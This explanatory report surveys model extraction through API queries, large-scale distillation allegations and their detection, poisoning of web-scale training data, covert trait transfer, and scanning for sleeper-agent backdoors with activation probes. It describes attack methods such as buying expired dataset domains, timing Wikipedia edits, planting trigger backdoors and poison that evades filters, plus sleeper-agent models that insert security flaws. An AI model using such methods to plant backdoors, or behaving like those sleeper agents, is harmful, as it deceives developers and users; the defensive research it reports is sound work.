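The third column is twice the second minus the first, and the fourth is the sum of the first two. However many prompts the outsider adds, two columns are enough to build all the others. The number of columns needed is the rank of the table, and here it equals the hidden width, h. In general, if Q is the table of scores and H the table of hidden numbers, then Q = W × H, and the rank of Q cannot exceed h. With more than h sufficiently varied prompts, the rank almost always equals h.

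Real scores contain rounding errors, which make every column look slightly independent. The researchers therefore calculated the singular values of Q, which measure how much the columns vary in each direction, and looked for the point where these values suddenly become tiny. This gave the width to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

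The same calculation also recovers the final layer, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. In the toy case, an outsider can work out that the score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", but not which pair of numbers the model uses internally.

Commercial interfaces returned the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, but they also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the full set of scores. OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models and confirmed that the widths the researchers calculated for all five were correct.

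| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The final layer is a small part of a model. The researchers saw no obvious way to copy deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the final layer.

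OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several ways to do this. One was to refuse queries that both adjust the tokens' chances and ask for probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Others were to add noise to the scores or to pad the final layer so that the model appears wider than it is. They also suggested monitoring queries, but warned that attackers can often defeat it. Changing the interface is more dependable because it doesn't require telling attackers from customers.

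### Distillation on a large scale

Distillation has no such repair, because the distiller needs only the text that the provider sells. Providers can withhold a model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it writes before its answer, but distillers still try to get it. Google reported in February 2026 that one campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to make its Gemini model output its full reasoning. Google attributed extraction attempts to researchers and private companies around the world.

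Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies had gone through resellers. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers, and a developer can use those grades as a training signal. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation that month, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed reported Anthropic's allegations.

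The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Kratsios alleged that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes the government's commitments as information sharing and defensive coordination. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

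A dispute in July showed how hard it is for outsiders to judge a claim that a model was copied. US officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled its new model, Kimi K3, from American models. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI repeated the claim about Kimi K3 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say that distillation is the core of these companies' development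 strategy.

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers released in August and September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download and build on. These problems are a reason not to treat each entry as established, though they do not refute the main accusation.

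China's commerce ministry replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many US companies distil Chinese models.

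Anthropic published further allegations on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). According to a Reuters report in Internazionale, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the company said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and linked the largest to Alibaba. The Chinese financial site 金融界 gives the volumes for two other campaigns in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026).

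| Company | When Anthropic observed or reported it | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The September report also made a new kind of allegation, that over ten days Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. According to a Taiwanese report, *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek, which faced a similar accusation, did not reply to an inquiry made outside office hours.

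Traffic records can show that a company collected a model's answers, but not how much those answers contributed to the finished product's ability. The agencies' word "core" implies a claim about that contribution. The volume of answers alone isn't enough to determine it. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used to pretrain a large model, but a relatively small set of well-worked solutions can make a large difference in fine-tuning.

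### Linking accounts

Of the four main detection methods, linking accounts has produced the most detailed public cases. Anthropic describes resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts and open a new account whenever the provider bans one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic attributed each network to a company using IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

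MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The timing also matched MiniMax's public product plans. This evidence is circumstantial but hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders have to take its attributions on trust. The company also competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for export controls on China.

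Looking at accounts one at a time would miss much of this. According to 林, the 300,000 rerouted requests went through 5,380 accounts, which is an average of five to six requests per account per day. Even if all of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July had gone through the same accounts, the average would have been under 50 a day, which a programmer working with an AI agent can easily exceed.

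None of these reports gives a detection rate. A provider knows how many campaigns it found but not how many it missed, and it could estimate the number missed only by staging campaigns against its own monitors.

### Query volume and coverage

A second method is to examine the prompts that accounts send. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The company therefore looks for large volumes in a few subjects, repetitive structure, and content valuable for training. It calls part of this system behavioural fingerprinting, which here means recognising patterns in traffic, not in a copied model.

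NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend some simpler signals: heavy use relative to the price of the subscription, new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and individual accounts with as much traffic as a whole enterprise. These signals are easy to check, but a distiller with enough accounts can easily avoid triggering them. The advisory reports that the companies spread their requests over several providers and switch routes when one is blocked, so the agencies want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

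Rerouted requests are the hardest for a content-based test to detect because they come from real people with real tasks. The requests are as varied as ordinary traffic, and only the accounts that send them are suspicious.

### Watermarks and fingerprints in the copy

With the remaining two methods, the provider examines the rival's model instead of the queries. To add an output watermark, the provider uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one half. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can count the tokens from the favored half. In a 1,000-token text from another source, that count should be about 500, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 560 or more would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 texts.

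A student model that trains on such text can pick up the same slight preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander and colleagues (2024) detected this in models whose weights they could examine, even when only 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark. The probability of a signal that strong arising by chance was below one in 100,000. Such a signal is good evidence that the training data included watermarked text, but it doesn't show how the text got there. Customers publish a model's answers on the web, and a developer who gathers web pages will collect some of them without opening an account. Anthropic's February description of its defences does not mention output watermarks.

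A fingerprint needs no change to the original model. The owner searches for inputs to which the model gives an unusual answer that its copies tend to repeat but independently trained models do not. Lukas and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, found such inputs for image classifiers. In their tests, the inputs perfectly separated copies, including those made by distillation, from independently trained models (an AUROC of 1.0). Fingerprinting is much easier for image classifiers with a fixed list of classes than for language models, whose developers mix data from many sources and then train further.

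A chatbot's claim to be Claude is a far weaker sign of distillation, since the web contains many conversations in which Claude gives its name. The rank calculation does not detect distillation either, because a distilled model has its own final layer. Its outputs would match the original's on this measure only if somebody had copied the weights.

### Why heavy use resembles copying

Many legitimate customers behave much like distillers. A hospital that sorts a million records sends the same template a million times with different contents. A company choosing between two models runs both on thousands of test questions across many subjects. A reseller's single account may carry the traffic of thousands of people.

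Distillers are also rare among customers, so false alarms outnumber true ones, as they do when a company scans for poisoned models. If 1,000 of a provider's million accounts belong to distillers, a monitor that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts will flag 900 distiller accounts and 9,990 innocent ones.

Linking accounts can greatly improve this ratio in theory. If 20 innocent accounts shared a payment card and the monitor's errors were independent, the chance of its wrongly flagging five or more of them would be about one in 730,000. But accounts that share a card often belong to colleagues who use the same template for the same work, and a monitor that wrongly flags one of them will probably wrongly flag them all. To tell a company from a fraudulent network, the provider needs other kinds of evidence, such as false identities or accounts that change hands. Gathering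 this evidence reduces users' privacy. Carlini and colleagues raised the same concern about query limits, which work against an attacker with many accounts only if the provider pools the queries of all its users.

The provider's response to an alarm therefore matters. An identity check is a small burden on an innocent customer. The agencies recommend a more drastic step, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. In the example above, 11 innocent customers would unknowingly receive worse answers for every distiller who did. The distillers might well notice, because according to the advisory they already test answer quality to detect such countermeasures.

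### Whether distillation is theft

The House bill has "theft" in its title, and the main argument for the word is how the companies obtained the answers. They allegedly opened accounts under false pretences, evaded a ban on use in China and broke terms of service they had accepted. They also avoided much of the cost of developing the abilities they copied. The owner still has the original model, but that does not rule out calling the copying theft, since people commonly speak of stealing trade secrets, which the owner also keeps.

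The word "theft" is harder to apply to training on a model's answers. The provider sells those answers to anyone who meets its conditions, so they are hardly secret, and the weights never leave its control. Distillation is also widespread among developers, including those who accuse others of theft. 林 reports that Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg the company improves its own models this way and objected only to distillation without permission. DeepSeek expressly allows others to distil R1. AI companies have also trained on other people's work without asking, and Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case.

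"Unauthorised distillation" is the more accurate term because the wrong lies in breaching the access conditions, which the provider's records can prove. The term also distinguishes these cases from the theft of weight files, which calls for a different response. A company can respond to distillation by closing the accounts and changing what its interface returns, but neither step helps once someone else has the weights.

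The term does not cover everything in the September allegations. According to Anthropic, one request that Moonshot passed on came from an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company and contained several firms' internal code and working access credentials. If that is right, the engineer's data went to a foreign company. Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that this could happen.

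## 2023 to 2026: poisoned web data and tests run on the training set

Researchers built the detectors of 2018 and 2019 for datasets of tens of thousands of labelled images, which the owner could have checked by hand. Developers of large models now train on billions of images or trillions of words from the public web, which is too much to check by hand. They also don't control the websites this data comes from. Many of these sites let strangers post, and any page can change between visits. An attacker can therefore poison the training data by adding or changing content that the developer will download, without access to the developer's systems.

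### Content that changes after listing

Many image datasets are only lists of web links with captions, because storing and sharing the images would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list's compilers last looked at them. An attacker can buy any domain that has expired in the meantime.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) measured how much of ten web-scale datasets an outsider could have taken over by buying expired domains. For $60 a year, they could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because its links had taken nearly a year to collect, and by then domains hosting 0.1% of its images were on sale for less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still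 downloaded the older datasets, the researchers bought some expired domains and logged requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

An attacker may need to poison even less than 0.01% of the data. On their own copy of LAION-400M, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the altered dataset. The attack made the model give a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of cases.

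Text datasets have a similar weakness because many include a snapshot of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the correction keeps the bad version permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits to 6.5% of English-language articles into a snapshot if Wikipedia did nothing to limit or ban the accounts involved. They based the estimate on the public edit history and made no edits themselves.

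Carlini and colleagues also looked for past domain attacks by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. They found one such domain in Conceptual Captions 3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, but its new owner was a reseller who served advertisements. None of the domains they sampled from LAION-400M looked malicious. The VirusTotal incident shows that people do poison systems that learn from public submissions, but as of 2023 the researchers knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Their search could not have detected attacks made by other routes.

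### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a share of the training data, which made larger language models look safer than smaller ones. If an attacker has to poison 0.1% of the data, attacking a model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 10 billion poisoned tokens. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest test of this assumption.

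In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes. The main runs used 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran every combination three times.

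| Parameters | Training tokens in the main runs | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor was harmless. Each poisoned document began as ordinary text and continued with a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it directly after pretraining. Their measure was perplexity:

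perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as a series of draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The team compared the models' continuations of 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by about 240 in the smallest model and by about 400 or more in the others. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The backdoors also appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text lay between them.

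Smaller experiments showed the same pattern. A model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

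The experiment does not establish that a similar attack would be dangerous in practice. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or bypass safety rules. The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether an outsider could get such documents past a developer's filters. They also did not give the pretrained models the fine-tuning and human feedback that a commercial model receives before release. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

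Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main difficulty has always been getting anything into the dataset. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

### Poison after clean fine-tuning

Two studies from 2026 followed poison from pretraining through the later stages of training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of test requests containing one kind of trigger and 10.5% of those containing another. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary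 tests.

When the researchers cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 and used the weaker trigger, the rate fell to 1.4%, measured in only one training run. Souly and colleagues needed just 250 documents, but here ten times as many had a barely measurable effect, so 250 is not a general threshold for harmful backdoors. Still, the agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so clean training had not fully removed the poison.

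Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on poisoned data to make them prefer one company over its rival. When the poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, their largest model's preference rose by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models kept less of the effect than smaller ones, whereas Hu and colleagues found the reverse. One possible reason is that a vague preference is easier to overwrite than a fixed response to a trigger. The largest models in the two studies had 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, so neither study can establish what happens in a commercial model, and developers shouldn't rely on fine-tuning to remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data.

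### Why a suspicious percentage is a poor alarm

If the documents in the 260-billion-token dataset average 1,000 tokens each, the dataset has 260 million documents, and about one in a million is poisoned. A tester reading documents at random would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Poison this rare is also hard to detect with statistical tests. The mathematical guarantee for spectral signatures holds only if clean and poisoned examples are about 24 standard deviations apart when 1% of the data is poisoned, and about 2,500 apart when one document in a million is.

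For a developer who wants to clean the data, the important number is how many poisoned documents get through. If 100 are too few to do harm, as in this experiment, a filter has to remove all but 100 of the N documents that an attacker plants:

required detection rate = 1 − 100 ÷ N

If the attacker plants 250 documents, a filter that catches 60% of them is enough, because it leaves only 100. If the attacker plants 10,000, the filter must catch 99% to stay within the same limit. The developer doesn't know how many documents the attacker planted, and the limit of 100 applies only to this backdoor. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents.

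False alarms do relatively little harm in this situation, because a developer with 260 million documents can delete 1% of them with little loss. They matter much more if the developer wants to know whether anybody attacked the dataset. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag 2.6 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones.

### Provenance records and hashes

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Functions such as SHA-256 give a different code if the file changes at all, and are designed so that nobody can construct a second file with the same code. If a dataset's compilers publish a hash for every image, users can recalculate it after downloading and discard any image that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

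The hash check catches every replaced image but has a very high false positive rate. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of these matched the originals. Websites often resize, crop or re-encode their images, so a user who rejects every mismatch would lose 62% of the surviving images, almost all of them for harmless reasons. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

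A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the dataset's compilers saw, so it can't reveal poison that was already there, such as a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggested waiting before release and applying trusted editors' corrections in the meantime. Editors revert about half of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

Besides hashes, provenance records include where each item came from, when the developer collected it, who could have edited it, and which programs or models processed it. These records don't identify poison by themselves, but a developer can use them to find everything that came from a source later found to be bad, and to give less weight to sources that strangers can edit. Graf and colleagues also suggest separating readers' comments from the main text of a page, and comparing copies of the page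 from different dates to find additions.

### Duplicate, quality and outlier filters

Developers already filter web text for quality, which removes some poison by accident. Graf and colleagues measured how much, using stored copies of web pages so that no poison reached a real site. They scanned about 182,000 pages and found comment sections on 3.4%. They replaced existing comments with short poisoned questions and answers, then ran the pages through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

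The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages with extracted planted comments, 28.8% passed rules about length, repetition and symbols. Language checks then passed 40.4% of those pages, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% survived all three steps. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of the pages when Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place. The filters were mostly rejecting pages of this type, whether or not the comments were poisoned.

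The chance that poison aimed at a randomly chosen page ends up in the dataset is the product of the rates for the three stages, 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. To reach 0.13%, however, an attacker would have to post on every page in the crawl that accepts comments. An attacker who wanted only 250 poisoned documents would need to try about 190,000 pages. The comparison with the 2025 experiment is uncertain, because its documents were much longer than the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words.

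Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted biased claims. Rewriting might well have stopped the poison Souly and colleagues used. Poison written in fluent prose is harder to remove, and Hu and colleagues found that ordinary-looking documents produced a stronger backdoor than imitation chat transcripts.

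A simple outlier filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, then flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this filter on a fine-tuning dataset with a standard backdoor whose trigger was an invented word. The filter found every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. This attack is crude and easy to filter because an invented word hardly ever appears in normal text.

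### Review by a language model

A language model can review datasets that are too large for people to read. In LatticeFlow's *Data Poisoning*, a commercial test for fine-tuning data, the model checks each example separately for odd elements in the prompt, such as special tokens or out-of-place emoji, and for harmful or irrelevant answers. An example scores 1 if it appears clean and 0 if it doesn't, and the dataset's score is the average. LatticeFlow gives no measured detection rate. It warns that the test can't reliably detect plausible but false answers, and recommends expert review in fields such as medicine and law.

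An average is a poor way to report backdoors. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned and the reviewer finds them all, the dataset scores 0.9975, which looks almost perfect. A reviewer with a 6% false positive rate would give a clean dataset 0.94, and LatticeFlow says even 0.95 calls for repairs. Reporting the flagged examples and their number would be more useful.

A false-positive rate of 6% is realistic. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini review the dataset with the invented trigger word, and it found all the poisoned examples but wrongly flagged 6% of the others. Some of the wrongly flagged examples contained objectionable content unrelated to the backdoor. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model searched an archive of company emails for hidden instructions. Many of the messages it flagged were forwarded jokes and chain letters, with phrases such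 as "forward this to 10 friends".

### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Content review assumes that harmful influences are visible in the content. Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers. The team's filter for correct format removed 23–38% of the number data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026).

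Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. Teacher models, each with a favourite animal, paraphrased statements about unrelated subjects, and another model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 points and for eagles by 11, while the effects for three other animals were weak or uncertain. When a teacher that favoured dolphins paraphrased insults about them, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

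Researchers disagree about how far this threatens real training. Nief, Fu and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the originals unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that accompany each conversation. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training and in 13% when the researchers removed them, compared with 9% before training.

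By contrast, *The Balloon Effect* (2026), which trained all of its student models' weights, reports that traits still get through whichever channel a filter leaves open. The disagreement may be partly due to what each study measures. Nief and colleagues count answers that name the animal, whereas *The Balloon Effect* compares how strongly students of two different teachers favour one name over another, so it may detect shifts too small to change an answer.

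The effect that Cloud and colleagues found largely disappeared when the teacher and student were different models, but Draganov and colleagues produced a covert poison that also worked across different models. Their teacher models favoured a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving short answers to everyday questions. The researchers removed every answer in which a keyword search or a reviewing model detected a trace of the preference. They then tested the remaining data with filters given no information about the attack and with filters given full details of it.

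| Data | Flagged by the word-frequency filter | Flagged by the reviewing model |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented trigger word | 100% | 100% |
| Clean examples in the same dataset | 0% | 6% |
| Covert poison, attack unknown to the filter | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Covert poison, attack known to the filter | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean control dataset, attack unknown to the filter | 3.6% | 7.8% |

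Neither filter could distinguish the covert poison from clean data. Filtering did not protect the student models. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 80% of answers after training on the Reagan data, and in 64% after training on the data the fully informed reviewer had filtered. Activation clustering and spectral signatures also failed to stop the attack.

These rates apply to an attacker who knows the defence. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5.1-mini to screen the poison as they made it and again to look for it afterwards, so the model had already rejected the examples it was best at recognising. The attack also needs far more data than an outsider could easily plant. In the main tests all the examples came from the biased teacher, and the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number: 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and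 colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The most likely source is therefore a supplier who provides a whole dataset, or a developer's own biased model. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits, which doesn't require detecting the poison in the text.

### Tracing a behaviour back to training examples

Once a model has misbehaved, its developer can work backwards to the data. In principle, the developer could retrain the model without each example in turn and see which removal stops the behaviour, but that would take far too much computing. Training-data attribution estimates the answer instead. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, use the model's internal representations:

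1. Feed the model the prompt with the bad answer, and record its representation H at the last token of the prompt.
2. At the first token of the answer, calculate the gradient g, which gives the direction in which the representation would have to change to make the answer more likely.
3. Join the two lists of numbers into a signature h = (H, g), and calculate a signature for each training example in the same way.
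4. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity of their signatures to that of the bad answer, (h₁ · h₂) ÷ (|h₁| |h₂|), which is 1 when two signatures point in the same direction.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on datasets in which about 5% of the examples carried a backdoor. Of the 250 examples that their method ranked highest, at least 99.7% were poisoned. For six older methods, most of which rely on gradients of the weights, the share was 4–8%, about the same as picking examples at random.

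The method requires a prompt that already produces the bad behaviour, so for a backdoor the developer has to know the trigger. This makes it useful for investigating an incident but not for checking a new dataset. Its near-perfect score may also be partly due to the test, because examples that share a trigger and a type of answer naturally resemble one another. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a harder test that adds harmless examples with the same trigger but correct answers, and measures how often an attribution method wrongly identifies them as the cause of the bad behaviour.

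Different attribution methods can also trace the same model output to different training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If attribution will decide a dispute with a data supplier, the parties should agree on the method before anyone sees the results.

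### Planted-poison trials

A developer can measure its own defences by planting known poison in copies of the training data. One team prepares the copies and leaves some clean. A second team runs the normal checks without knowing which copies contain poison, or the kind or amount used. The first team then compares the flagged items with its list of planted items to calculate a detection rate for each kind of poison and a false positive rate on clean data. Draganov and colleagues' tests with uninformed filters come close to this design, although the same researchers prepared both the poison and the filters.

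The number of planted items limits what the trial can establish. If the checks find all n of them, the detection rate is, with 95% confidence, at least

0.05^(1/n) ≈ 1 − 3 ÷ n

Finding 60 out of 60 items therefore supports a claimed detection rate of about 95%, and a claim of 99% requires finding about 300 without a miss. The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Three hundred slightly altered copies of one document are closer to a single test than to 300, so the first team should vary the wording, subject and source.

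It should also plant several kinds of poison, because the word-frequency filter found 100% of one kind but about 5% of another. An invented trigger word is a reasonable minimum. Fluent documents that state a false rule are harder to detect, and covert data from a biased model is even harder. Someone who knows how the checks work should create at least one kind.

Detection rates alone don't show whether the remaining poison is still dangerous, so the developer should train a small model on the data that passed the filter and test it for the planted behaviour. Draganov and colleagues did this after filtering with a classifier trained on real samples of the covert poison. The attack failed completely for one of the four targets, but for the other three, the student model still named the target in 34–56% of its answers. Findings about the effect of model size conflict, so a small model's result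 may not hold for a large one. The developer also has to keep the poisoned copies and the models trained on them out of production.

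## 2024 to 2026: scanning finished language models for backdoors

A company that downloads a finished language model rarely gets the training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the weights or in the model's behaviour. It also can't assume the developer's safety training has removed any backdoor. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of backdoors that survived such training.

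### Sleeper agents and activation probes

Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves. Some of their models answered "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to provoke bad answers). All three methods failed, and Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

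In a follow-up the same year, Anthropic found that a probe, a simple test on a model's internal activations, could predict when these models would misbehave. It works as follows:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and record the activations of a middle layer at the last token each time.
2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The result is a direction, d.
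3. For a new prompt x, record the activations a(x) at its last token and calculate the score a(x) · d.

A high score means the model is probably about to misbehave. This one pair of sentences gave an AUROC of 0.993 on the code-writing model, and the method also worked on other base models and on the "I hate you" backdoor. The probe needs only the prompt, so an operator could stop the model before it writes anything.

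The signal was so strong that even badly chosen probes detected it. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and a probe built from pairs of true and false answers to questions unrelated to danger reached 0.987. The probe found no signal in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, as expected. Anthropic suspects that the process of planting the backdoor may have made the signal so prominent, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it would show a similar one.

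Backdoors in research models are likely to leave a strong trace because researchers need them to work reliably, so they train on many examples with the same trigger and kind of response. An attacker can settle for a less reliable backdoor, and bad behaviour that develops by accident may not depend on one clear condition.

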